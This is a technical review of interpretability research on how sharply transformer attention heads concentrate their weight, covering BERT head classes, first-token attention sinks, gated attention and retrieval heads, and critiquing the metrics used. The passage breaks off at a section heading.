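Ramsauer and colleagues sorted BERT's heads by median 90% count into the four classes mentioned earlier. The table gives each class's boundaries for sequences of $N$ and 512 tokens, and the layers of the standard-sized BERT model where they found that class most often. The last column, which follows by arithmetic, gives the possible range of the largest weight in a single row of attention weights whose 90% count falls in the class.

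| Class | Median 90% count | Count at 512 tokens | Where it is common | Possible maximum weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Above $N/2$ | 257 or more | First layer | 0.002 to 0.80 |
| II | $N/8$ to $N/2$ | 65 to 256 | Layers 3 to 5 | 0.004 to 0.89 |
| III | $N/32$ to $N/8$ | 17 to 64 | Last layers | 0.01 to just under 0.90 |
| IV | At most $N/32$ | 1 to 16 | Layers 6 to 8 | 0.06 to 1 |

The ranges overlap almost completely. A head that gives one token 0.80 and splits the remaining 0.20 evenly over the other 511 needs 257 tokens to reach 0.90, so it belongs to the broadest class. Another head might split 0.90 evenly among 16 tokens, giving each less than 0.06, and belong to the narrowest class. By maximum weight, the first head is far more concentrated than the second.

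The classes are more useful for ruling out dominance. A row in which one token has at least 0.90 of the weight has a 90% count of exactly 1. Every head in classes I, II and III has a median count above 16, so in at least half of its measured rows, no token reaches 0.90. These heads therefore don't show single-token dominance at that threshold. Neither do most heads in BERT's first and last layers, where classes I and III respectively predominate. The classification can't determine whether heads in class IV do.

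Shorter sequences narrow the gap somewhat. Ramsauer and colleagues also trained a smaller BERT, with 12 layers of 4 heads each, on sequences of 128 tokens, and divided the class boundaries by four to match. The narrowest class then allows at most 4 tokens, so the top token has an attention weight of at least 0.225, which still allows an even split among four tokens.

They suggest that averaging operations could replace the class I heads, because heads that spread their weight so widely seem to need neither fine-grained attention nor much sensitivity to the input. They propose a head whose weights follow a fixed bell curve over positions, whatever the words are. This would cut the number of parameters that set the attention weights in the standard BERT by a factor of nearly a hundred. But a high 90% count alone is weak support for this idea. The head with 0.80 on one token is also in class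 I, and a fixed bell curve could not replace it if the favoured token changed with the text.

In both BERT surveys, the broadest heads are in the lower layers. Class IV is common in layers 6 to 8, and Clark and colleagues found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator token, a marker that BERT's input format places between and after texts. Each passage contains only two of these markers, so some of the narrow heads may be narrow because they attend to a separator rather than to a relevant word.

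### Entropy by layer in decoder models

There is less published evidence than one might expect on how concentration changes with depth in decoder models. *Value Residual Learning* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared layers in the open models Llama 8B and Mistral 7B, and described a pattern of "concentration - dispersion - concentration" from the first layers to the last. There are two difficulties in using this result.

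One doubt is about the direction of the pattern. Their formula is ordinary entropy, which falls as attention concentrates, but they write that higher values mean more clustering on specific tokens. If they read their curves by that rule, the true pattern is the reverse, with attention dispersed in the early layers, concentrated in the middle and dispersed again at the end. The reversed reading would fit better with BERT, and with a remark in *ProxyAttn* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) that the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is very dense, meaning that its heads spread their weight over many tokens.

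The other difficulty is that Zhou and colleagues average the attention each token receives over all query positions before computing the entropy, which can only overstate the spread at individual positions. A low value therefore means that attention at individual query positions is concentrated and falls largely on the same few tokens each time, but a high value is compatible with any degree of concentration.

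The paper's other observations support the same conclusion, whichever way the scale is read. The trained models showed this concentration, but a model with random weights did not. In a 468-million-parameter model that the researchers trained themselves, clustering increased with depth, and much of it was on the first token.

The entropies quoted earlier for LLaMA-8B are equivalent to attention spread evenly over about 3.4 tokens when the first token is included and 13.6 when it is excluded. Much of a model's apparent concentration may therefore come from the first token, which carries little content.

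The widest survey of decoder models is *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026), which covers 67 open models with 0.27 to 117 billion parameters. It measures a different quantity, the attention weight each token receives from a head, averaged over query positions and multiplied by the size of what the head copies from that token. The survey used 850 documents, 50 from each of 17 domains of the Pile, a large collection of English-language text.

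Summed over tokens, this gives each head's share of the model's total attention, and the shares barely change from one set of documents to another. Within one model, the profile of shares across layers correlated at 0.99 between two halves of the documents, compared with 0.37 between models of different architectures. A head's weights sum to one at every query position, so without the size factor every head would have the same share. The differences between heads come from how much they write, which depends on the OV circuit as well as on where they attend, so the profile can't describe how sharply each head attends.

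### One percent of a long context can be a thousand tokens

Most of the recent figures on concentration come from research on sparse attention, which reduces the computation needed for long inputs by skipping tokens that would get little weight. Researchers in this field usually report what fraction of the tokens gets most of the weight, for example that 1% of the tokens get 95% of it. Such a figure doesn't show that a single token dominates, because it is compatible with almost any maximum weight.

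| Visible tokens | 1% of them | Smallest possible maximum weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.0095 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.00095 |

In a context of 100 tokens, the claim means that a single token holds 95% of the weight. In a context of 100,000, it means that a thousand tokens together hold 95%. If they share it evenly, and the other 99,000 tokens evenly share the remaining 5%, the entropy is 7.3 nats and the effective number of tokens is about 1,500. The thousand tokens would also hold 95% if one of them had 94% and the other 999 shared 1%.

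The fraction of tokens skipped is the right number for saving computation, since skipping 99% of them saves nearly 99% of the work whether one token is left or a thousand. Working out what a head has retrieved requires the number of tokens left, and preferably their attention weights.

Wang and colleagues' figures show how far the two can diverge. Their method divides the context into blocks of neighbouring tokens, estimates how many blocks each head needs to reach a chosen share of the attention weight, and computes attention only for that many. They tested it on inputs from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens and counted longer inputs more heavily in the average.

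| Model | Target share of weight | Attention skipped | Attention kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.90 | 80% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.95 | 69% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct 1M | 0.90 | 74% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct 1M | 0.95 | 61% | 39% |

If the 20% in the first row held at the longest inputs, the heads would need about 26,000 tokens on average to cover 0.90 of their weight. This is far more than one token, but it probably overestimates the 90% count considerably, for three reasons. First, a block counts in full even if only one of its tokens has any weight, so with blocks of 128 tokens, ten important tokens in ten different blocks would count as 1,280. Second, the method averages the weights over a group of query positions before counting, so the count combines the tokens that different positions attend to. Third, the count never goes below 2,048 tokens,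 which is half the length of the shortest inputs.

These problems have less effect on the difference between the two thresholds. In Llama, raising the target from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the share of blocks kept from 20% to 31%. Covering another 5% of the weight therefore takes more than half as many blocks as covering the first 90%. This suggests that, beyond the important tokens, a long tail of small weights is scattered over much of the context. Measuring how much the model needs that tail would require removing it.

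### A test based on maximum weight

Zhang, You and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of High Dimensionality Issue in Transformer for Long-context Modeling*, come closest to measuring maximum weights in decoder models. They call a row of attention weights over $L$ tokens $\rho$-sparse if

$$\max_j \alpha_j > \frac{1}{L\rho}$$

An even split would give each token $1/L$ of the attention, so with $\rho$ set to 0.02, the test is whether any token gets more than 50 times its even share. On text from SlimPajama, a large training corpus, and WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the estimated probability of this approached 1 by a context length of 400 tokens in Llama 2 7B and 300 tokens in Qwen2.5 7B.

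The threshold is $1/(400 \times 0.02)$, or 0.125, for Llama at 400 tokens and 0.167 for Qwen at 300. Nearly every row measured had a maximum weight above these values, so attention was far from even. But a row that split its weight equally among seven tokens would pass the Llama test, and one that split it among five would pass the Qwen test. A head that put most of its weight on an attention sink at the first token would also pass, because the test includes that token. In a related experiment with several values of $\rho$, Zhang and colleagues looked at layers 24 and 30 of a 32-layer model, whereas the BERT surveys found the broadest heads in the early layers.

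Zhang and colleagues conclude that attention becomes sparser as the context gets longer. Part of this increase comes from their test, whose threshold falls as the context grows. With $\rho$ at 0.02, the threshold is 1 for a context of 50 tokens, which no attention weight can exceed. It falls to 0.125 at 400 tokens and 0.05 at 1,000. A head whose maximum weight stayed at 0.10 would therefore fail at 400 tokens and pass at 600. A test for single-token dominance would need a fixed, high threshold, such as 0.90. Their test reaches that value only at about 56 tokens, which is too short to show how heads behave in long contexts.

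### Do heads differ in how sharply they attend, or in where?

Heads differ greatly from one another, which the averages above don't show. Wang and colleagues studied these differences by running Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on inputs of about 8,000 tokens from a synthetic test in which the model has to find one fact hidden in a long text. For each head, they took the 1,024 tokens with the most weight and added up the weight that each of the other heads in the layer gave to those tokens. The totals were very high outside the dense first layer.

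Wang and colleagues then ranked all tokens by their average weight across heads and added up each head's weights in that order. Every head gave substantial weight to the top tokens, but some had nearly all their weight there, while others still had significant weight much further down. They conclude that heads differ mainly in how concentrated their attention is, and much less in which tokens get the most weight. Their method therefore uses a single averaged head to rank blocks for all 32 heads of a Llama layer, but sets a separate budget for each head. For Qwen, whose heads were less alike, they used four averaged heads.

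The finding holds at a coarse scale. A set of 1,024 tokens is an eighth of the context, so two heads can put most of their weight on different tokens and still overlap almost perfectly. For example, one head might give a weight of 0.9 to token A and 0.001 to token B, while a second head does the reverse. In a context of 8,000 tokens, 0.001 is far above the average weight, so both tokens would normally be in both heads' top 1,024, and the overlap would be at least 0.9 in both directions. A first token that attracts weight from every head would raise the overlap further, as would the task itself, which contains only one fact to find.

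Maiorca and colleagues provide some support from a much larger sample. They added up attention over all the heads in each model and ranked the tokens by their totals. On average, a model's ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other 66 models on the same document, but only 0.02 with the consensus on a different one. Which tokens attract attention therefore depends largely on the text. But adding up the heads removes any disagreement between them, so this is only indirect evidence about individual heads.

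If the finding generalises, a single figure for a model's typical concentration would be of limited use. Some heads could put nearly all their weight on one token while others need thousands of tokens to reach 90%, even though they all draw on much the same region of the text. A single layer could contain many heads of both kinds, giving examples to both sides of the disagreement about all-or-nothing attention.

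### The missing distribution

No published survey appears to report how the maximum attention weight at each query position is distributed across all the heads of a current language model. This distribution would show what share of positions have a weight above 0.9 and whether intermediate values are common. Buck Shlegeris recalled that most heads stay well below 0.9, and remarked nearly two years ago that the graph would be easy to make, but the literature has apparently not tested his recollection.

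Tools for measuring how concentrated heads are across a whole model now exist. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) released an interactive viewer for attention heads, developed at Anthropic, with a public demonstration that covers every head of Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google. The viewer sorts example texts by their maximum attention weight and plots heads against one another on several measures, which include entropy according to the accompanying code, *headvis*. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the internals of open models, has built the viewer into its pages and shows the distribution of maximum attention for each head of the models it covers, such as Qwen 3.5 0.8B, which has 192 heads. Visitors to its page on Gemma 3 12B can also search for heads by entropy. Nobody seems to have combined the plots for individual heads into a summary of a whole model.

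Browsing heads one at a time is a poor substitute, because the viewer is designed to show each head at its most active. Luger and colleagues usually begin with a head that is extreme on some measure and look at the texts that activate it most strongly. This is a sensible way to find out what a head does, but it tends to make heads look sharper than they are on ordinary text. They also warn that a head's behaviour across all kinds of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

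One of their examples also shows how much can depend on the choice of text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, a head's attention weight from the name "Ivory Coast" to one particular word was 0.87. When they replaced that name with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. They then tried the other 51 African countries, and the median weight was 0.27. This median lies well between the first two weights, which on their own might have suggested that the head switches on and off.

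## How much of the concentration falls on the first token?

In decoder models, the first token often gets the largest attention weight, whatever the text is about. In Llama 3.1 8B, it gets 71% of the attention weight on average but accounts for only about 14% of what the attention layers write. A head that puts nearly all its weight on the first token meets the definition of single-token dominance but retrieves little or nothing from the text.

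### Why weight collects on the first token

A head that has something to copy only after certain words must still assign weights that sum to one at every other query position. If it spread them evenly there, it would add a blend of the whole context to the token's vector, which would mostly be noise. If it instead puts nearly all the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, it adds very little. The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it, and because it can attend only to itself, so its vector doesn't depend on the rest of the text.

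Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, reproduced this behaviour in a one-layer transformer with a single head. They generated sequences from 64 characters, usually choosing the next character with fixed probabilities that depended only on the current one. But after any of three trigger characters (t, e and the space), the next character was a copy of the one before the trigger. The part of the trained model that handles each token separately learned the fixed probabilities, and the head learned the copying. The head attended to the preceding character from a trigger, and mainly to the start token from any other character. The start token had the smallest value vector in the sequence.

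Their analysis describes a feedback loop in training. As the start token gets more weight at idle positions, training shrinks its value vector, which makes the start token a better place to put weight. The loop ends in a stable phase in which the start token's score is nearly the same from all other query positions. Guo and colleagues found the same loop and stable phase when they followed the open language model OLMo 7B through training.

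Softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to one, so a head with nothing to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that on a similar trigger task, a softmax model with low error must have a strong sink at every position without a trigger. In the paper's experiment, a one-head softmax model put nearly all its weight on the first position whenever there was no trigger, with hardly any variation over 1,000 test sequences. A second model with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one, was about as accurate but put almost no weight on the first position.

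*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) offers a second explanation, which concerns the whole model. Each attention layer mixes the tokens' vectors, so after many layers the vectors can become hard to tell apart. Heads that put most of their attention on the first token slow this down. The researchers changed one word of a prompt for Google's Gemma 7B from "greatest" to "best". The change affected the other tokens' vectors much more when the researchers had also removed the start token.

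They also trained models of about 120 million parameters with different context lengths, on the same total amount of text. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on contexts of 128 tokens and much more common in those trained on longer contexts, although all the models predicted text about equally well. This result fits the mixing explanation, but it also fits the simpler one, because a longer context contains more irrelevant tokens that an idle head has to avoid attending to.

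### The sink metric and Llama 3.1

Barbero and colleagues use a metric from *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024). For each head, they average the weight on the first token over all query positions, then count the heads whose average exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell,h} \mathbf{1}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{i1} > \varepsilon\right]$$

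Here $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of heads per layer and $T$ the number of tokens, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The usual threshold is 0.3. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* says there is no principled way to choose the threshold, and recommends fixing the text length, for example at 64 tokens. At that length, a head that always spread its weight evenly would average 0.07 on the first token, so a diffuse head would not easily reach 0.3 or 0.8.

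For the Llama 3.1 models, Barbero and colleagues used the strict threshold of 0.8 and 170 prompts. The last column below is calculated from their results.

| Model | Heads | Heads averaging above 0.8 on the first token | Lowest average weight this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73% | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78% | 0.63 |

The percentages are shares of heads, not shares of attention. Barbero and colleagues write in their introduction that almost 80% of the attention in the 405B model goes to the start token in a typical prompt. That may well be true, but the 78% in the table guarantees only that the average weight on that token is at least 0.63.

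Buck Shlegeris recalled that the maximum weight of most heads is well below 0.9. These figures make that doubtful for the two larger models if the first token counts. A head's maximum weight can't be smaller than its weight on the first token, so about three quarters of heads in those models have an average maximum weight of at least 0.8. He could still be right about the rest of the text, which is probably what matters for Linda Linsefors's question about how models compute.

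The metric can also miss heads at rest, because it measures attention to only one position. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model and found that, without a start token, its attention was split between the first word and a full stop. BERT's heads similarly attended to separator tokens. How sinks develop across layers also depends on the model family. According to *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026), Llama has strong sinks from the first layer measured, Gemma's form early and strengthen later, and Qwen3.6 moves in and out of sink-like states from layer to layer.

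The token that collects the attention doesn't have to be a special one, but a model can come to depend on a special token. Barbero and colleagues trained one small model without a fixed start token, and its sink rate was 65% whether or not they put one in front of the test texts. For another model, trained with the start token always in first position, the sink rate was 91% with the token and 0.05% without it. Removing the token also raised that model's prediction error (the validation loss) from 2.69 to 7.56.

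### What the first token contributes

An attention weight measures how much of a token's value a head takes, but not how large that value is or whether it agrees with the rest of the output. Cunningham and Cirone, in *Contribution Weights*, combine all three:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\ \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = \alpha_{ij}\cdot\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\cdot\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

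In this formula, $\tilde v_j$ is what the head's output would be if token $j$ had all the attention weight, and $o_i$ is the actual output at query position $i$. The factors are the attention weight, the length of $\tilde v_j$ relative to that of $o_i$, and the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Contribution weights sum to one, like attention weights, but can be negative.

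Suppose a head gives the first token an attention weight of 0.7 and one other token 0.3, and that all value vectors lie on a single line. The first token's value is 0.1 and the other token's is 1, so the output is 0.07 + 0.30 = 0.37. The first token then contributes only 19% of the output, despite receiving 70% of the attention, and the other token contributes 81%. If the first token's value were −0.1, the output would be 0.23, and the two tokens would contribute −30% and 130% of it.

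Cunningham and Cirone checked the measure by deleting tokens' values and recording how much worse four language models became at predicting text. Deleting the tokens with the highest contribution weights did more damage than deleting those with the highest attention weights, and deleting the lowest-ranked tokens did less. These tests excluded sink tokens. When the researchers included them, deleting the tokens with the highest attention weights made the models collapse immediately.

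The reported averages over layers and heads for Llama 3.1 8B on educational web text are shown here with the corresponding effective numbers of tokens.

| Measure | Weight on first token | Entropy with first token | Effective number | Entropy without it | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.71 | 1.21 | 3.4 | 2.61 | 13.6 |
| Attention weight × value length | 0.16 | 2.30 | 10.0 | 2.58 | 13.2 |
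| Contribution weight | 0.14 | 1.79 | 6.0 | 2.27 | 9.7 |

The 3B model's weights on the first token are identical to the 8B model's in all three rows. This may be a copying error, but the paper's text repeats 0.708 and 0.142 for the 8B model. Because contributions can be negative, Cunningham and Cirone drop the signs and rescale before computing the entropy.

Taking values into account lowers the effective number of ordinary tokens from about 14 to about 10, so the values sharpen the selection but do not narrow it to one token. Both numbers are exponentials of an average, which makes them geometric means over rows, and the arithmetic means would be at least as high.

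The figure of 14 may be too high, though. When a head gives 0.99 of its attention to the first token, how the other tokens share the remaining 0.01 hardly matters. But excluding the first token and rescaling the rest makes this row count as much as one in which the head is copying. If the leftover weight in such rows is scattered widely, it will inflate the average spread.

Papamichalis and Ruane's identity, $H = H_b(s) + (1-s)H(\pi)$, shows how much this could matter. Here $s$ is the weight on the first token and $\pi$ is the distribution of the remaining weight over the other tokens. Since $s$ averages 0.71, the first term can average at most 0.60 nats, so the second must account for at least 0.61 of the total 1.21 nats. Dividing by 0.29, the average weight outside the first token, gives an entropy of at least 2.1 nats over the other tokens, equivalent to an even spread over about eight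 of them.

This estimate weights each row by the attention it gives to ordinary tokens, so idle positions barely affect it. It assumes that the two published averages cover comparable text. If they do, a single token is far from dominating this model's attention to ordinary tokens on average, though some heads may pick one token and others may spread their weight over dozens.

### Do heads switch between resting and copying?

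If the first token's score is nearly constant, its weight depends only on how the other scores compare with it. Call that score $s_1$ and combine the rest into $R = \ln\sum_{j>1} e^{s_j}$. Then

$$\alpha_{i1} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{R - s_1}}$$

The weight on the first token is 0.9 when $R$ is 2.2 below $s_1$, 0.5 when they are equal and 0.1 when $R$ is 2.2 above. The weight changes smoothly with $R$, so a resting place doesn't by itself make a head switch on and off. A head switches only if relevant tokens raise $R$ from well below $s_1$ to well above it, and few positions have $R$ close to $s_1$.

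Some heads seem to meet this condition. Guo and colleagues call a head active at a token if it contributes significantly to that token's vector, and dormant if its contribution is minimal. They found a head in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B that is active on code from GitHub but dormant on Wikipedia text, and report that many heads switch between the two states depending on the kind of text. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. In their example, the apostrophe has the largest value vector and the start token has the smallest, so the head contributes a lot when it attends to the apostrophe and little otherwise.

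The Gemma head is better evidence for on-off switching because it changes between query positions in the same text. A difference between Wikipedia and GitHub text could arise without switching, if a head put a steady 0.9 of its attention on the first token in one and a steady 0.5 in the other. Both heads are examples of interpretable heads, so they show that such heads exist but not how common they are.

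Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, found that between 31% and 44% of heads had collapsed onto the first token in four models from the open multilingual BLOOM family. He reports that a head's average weight there is usually either close to zero or above 0.8. This doesn't fill the gap, because it is a difference between heads, and a head that rests on the first token at every position never switches on. Intermediate averages also aren't as rare as he suggests, since his data include a column of 18 heads in the 1.7-billion-parameter model whose averages all lie between 0.17 and 0.67.

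BLOOM's position method lowers each attention score in proportion to distance. Schallon attributes the collapse to this method and says that the collapsed heads have the steepest penalties, but by the formula he gives, they have some of the gentlest. In a model with 16 heads per layer, the penalty for a token 100 positions back is 71 points in the first head but only 0.4 in the last. The collapse is more likely to occur in heads with gentle penalties because only they can attend to the first token from far away.

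### Can heads at rest be removed?

If a head puts most of its attention on a token whose value vector is close to zero, removing the head should make little difference. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by disabling one head at a time in Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B and measuring accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on school and university subjects. Disabling heads with a high average weight on the first token consistently had minimal effect. In the deeper layers, heads with a higher average weight on the first token tended to be less important to the model's performance. The paper concludes that such heads are redundant and can be pruned.

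However, the test covers only one kind of task. Guo and colleagues' Llama 2 head is dormant on Wikipedia text, so it would look dispensable in a test on that text. Removing it might hurt performance only when the model reads code. Removing heads one at a time also can't show whether many can be removed at once, because the remaining heads may make up for the loss of one but not of a hundred.

*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports a different result for models that process sound and video as well as text. Removing one head with a sink score of 0.70 changed overall performance by +0.70%, while removing other heads with similar scores had the opposite effect. A high sink score alone is therefore not a safe guide to which heads can be removed from those models.

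Schallon tried to revive BLOOM's collapsed heads instead. He reset their query, key and value matrices to random numbers and retrained only those heads, which raised the number of healthy heads in the 1.7-billion-parameter model from 242 to 379 out of 384. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 17.0 to 15.1 on the training text but rose from 21.5 to 28.8 on a set of other prompts. In a version retrained on ordinary web text, perplexity on unseen web text fell from 32.4 to 29.3, so the revived heads could learn something useful, though some of the gain may come from extra training on similar text. This version also did worse on the other prompts.

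### Is the first token passive?

Cunningham and Cirone argue that attention to the first token actively suppresses the output, whereas the simplest account is that it does nothing. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's value vector tends to point slightly away from those of other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while ordinary tokens' value vectors have an average cosine of about 0.2 with one another. Many small weights on irrelevant tokens therefore add up in a shared direction, and the first token partly cancels the sum.

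To test whether the first token's value matters, researchers scaled it down in layers 2 to 30 without changing the token's attention weights. Perplexity rose steadily as the value shrank towards zero. This is good evidence that what the first token writes matters, because removing a purely passive token's value would have had little effect. The outputs of heads that write little also changed direction. They lay outside the cone that contains 90% of ordinary tokens' values when the first token's value was intact, but inside it when that value was set to zero.

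Their other argument is weaker. They found that a head's output is often smallest when the first token has somewhat less than all the weight, and fitted this with the formula

$$\|o_i\| \approx \sqrt{\alpha^2\|\tilde v_1\|^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the first token, $\kappa$ the typical length of the other tokens' combined value, and $\gamma$ the dot product between the two. Say the first token's value has length 0.3, $\kappa$ is 1 and the cosine is −0.2, which makes $\gamma$ −0.06. The output is then shortest at a weight of 0.88, where its length is 0.27, compared with 0.30 at a weight of 1.

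They attribute this dip to the first token opposing the others. But if the vectors were perpendicular, with a cosine of zero, the minimum in the same example would still be at 0.92, with an output of 0.29. Opposition makes the dip deeper but isn't needed to explain it, so the perplexity experiment is the main evidence for active suppression.

The first token seems to write largely the same thing from one text to the next, at least in some models. Owen and colleagues studied massive activations, which are extremely large numbers in the vectors of a few tokens, usually including the first, and which other researchers had linked to sinks. Setting these activations to zero in Llama 2 7B raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.13 to 8,977, but replacing them with averages from other texts left it at 5.13. In Falcon 2 11B, setting them to zero raised perplexity only from 4.91 to 5.28. Changing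 these activations also affects keys and attention weights, so this is a less specific test than scaling the first token's value.

These findings are compatible with the idea that the first token is a resting place for attention. In Llama, a head resting there appears to write a small fixed correction that the model depends on, but no information about the particular text. A measure of retrieval should therefore still distinguish weight on the first token from weight on a relevant word.

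### Models that don't need a resting place

If heads attend to the first token because they have no other way to output almost nothing, giving them another way should reduce that attention. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this by multiplying each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the vector at the query position. The attention weights still sum to one, but a gate near 0 brings the head's output close to zero.

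The gate reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. In one layer with an especially strong sink, the share fell from 83% to 4%. The models also performed better. In a model with 15 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active per token, perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76 and the MMLU score rose from 58.8 to 60.8.

OpenAI's open gpt-oss models instead give each head's softmax a learned extra slot of the kind described earlier. The slot's score is called a sink logit. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Miller to add a constant to the softmax denominator. According to *Heads of Security* (2026), gpt-oss discards the weight on this slot without rescaling the rest. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* proves that this is equivalent to an ordinary softmax followed by a gate on the head's output. For any given scores,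 the slot doesn't change the real tokens' weights relative to one another.

*Softpick* (2025) compares sink rates, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3, in models trained with several of these designs. It also counts attention weights that are exactly zero.

| Design | Heads above 0.2 | Heads above 0.3 | Weights of exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 48% | 35% | 0.16% |
| Softmax with 1 added to the denominator | 24% | 16% | 0.12% |
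| Learned sink logit, as in gpt-oss | 19% | 9% | 0.05% |
| Gated attention | 5% | 2% | 0.73% |
| Softmax with ReLU | 8% | 5% | 29% |

A gate removes more of the sinks than an empty slot does. This may be because the slot in gpt-oss has no value vector, so a head resting there writes nothing, whereas a head resting on the first token can still write a fixed correction. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests a similar reason why gpt-oss 20B still has first-token sinks, particularly in its middle layers. The readings for this model also rise and fall from layer to layer, because some layers can attend only to nearby tokens. *Before Attention Sinks Form* warns that once the first token is outside that window, a weight of zero on it doesn't show whether the head is at rest.

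Giving heads an extra slot with its own learned value doesn't end the concentration either. When Owen and colleagues added one to the heads of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, much of the attention moved there. In their Llama model, attention moved to the slot in layers 3 to 6 and then back to the start token. Of several other changes to training and architecture, some reduced the concentration, but none eliminated it.

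It is less clear whether attention to ordinary words becomes sharper once the sink is gone. Qiu and colleagues report that in the final layer, where the ungated model already tended to attend to individual tokens, the gate strengthened this tendency. This evidence comes from one layer and uses weights averaged over query positions. *Softpick* shows a head from a model that replaces the softmax with a function that can set all the weights to zero. The head shuts off completely on one text and attends to a few specific tokens on two others. This is clearer on-off switching than an ordinary softmax can produce.

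Comparing the two models' maximum weights directly would be misleading. Removing a sink that held 0.8 of the weight makes a row look more diffuse, even if the head divides its attention among ordinary words exactly as before. A fairer comparison would leave out the first token in the ordinary model and, in the gated model, count each query position according to how far its gate is open. Where the gate is closed, the attention weights still sum to one but don't affect the output.

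## Which heads pick one token, and what do they do when several match?

Interpretability researchers often name a head after the token it attends to. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the query position, a duplicate-token head to an earlier copy of the current token, and an induction head to the token that followed an earlier copy. The few published attention weights are lower than one would expect if these heads picked a single token, as their names imply. Most tests use prompts in which only one token fits. When several tokens fit equally well, most of the heads studied spread their weight among them.

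### Name-copying heads in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one name. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a drink to". The correct completion is Mary, the name that appears only once. Across such sentences, the model gives the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

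Duplicate-token heads attend from the second John to the first, and induction heads attend from the second John to the word after the first John. Both detect that John is repeated. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend from the last word to the second John and pass on this information. Three name-mover heads then attend from the last word to Mary and copy the name into the prediction.

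The name movers give Mary an average weight of 0.59, and the S-inhibition heads give the second John 0.51. With an average of 0.59, at most 66% of the weights can reach 0.9, so a name mover gives the right name less than 0.9 in at least a third of cases, even in sentences written for the task it performs. Some of the missing weight may sit on a single other token, such as the first, so these averages don't rule out single-token dominance. Buck Shlegeris, one of the paper's authors, later recalled that most heads have maximum weights well below 0.9.

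For the other groups, Wang and colleagues report ranks instead of weights. Their two previous-token heads have the highest average weight on the previous token of any heads in the model, and their two induction heads are among the top five on the corresponding score. A high rank doesn't show how concentrated a head's attention is, because all the heads might score low. Some heads of the same kinds are clearly weak. One "fuzzy" induction head gives the expected token a weight of less than 0.1, though this is more than it gives any other token except the start token.

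### Retrieval heads in long contexts

Some heads fetch information from thousands of tokens back. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, looked for these retrieval heads in two Qwen3 models. They inserted the same passage at the beginning and end of a long document and measured how much weight each head put on the earlier copy when processing the later one. In one model, they selected the 210 highest-scoring heads of 1,536. They then reported how many tokens accounted for 90% of the weight in each of three retrieval heads.

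| Retrieval head | 32K context | 64K context | 128K context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 43, head 31 | 55 | 21 | 42 |
| Layer 2, head 19 | 4,540 | 10,468 | 9,858 |
| Layer 24, head 25 | 13,836 | 24,621 | 39,614 |

The layer 24 head needs more than a third of a 64K context, over a thousand times as many tokens as the layer 43 head. Both count as retrieval heads because the selection score adds up the weight on the whole earlier passage, however the head divides it among the tokens. The layer 43 head could still split its weight evenly across 21 tokens, at about 0.04 each, so the table can't show that it picks one token.

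The counts are approximate because the method chooses tokens with a compressed version of the attention scores. A cruder compression raised the layer 24 head's count at 64K to 45,280, but an error of that size would not account for a thousandfold difference.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the same retrieval head can be close to all-or-nothing at one query position and very diffuse at another, depending on what the model has to find. When the model had to find a single fact in a long text, two tokens held 96.6% of a head's weight, so the larger of them held at least 48%. When the query was the word "Galápagos" in a long passage, about 8,000 tokens, many of them related in meaning, were needed to reach 90% of the weight.

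### Heads that blend the last fifty tokens

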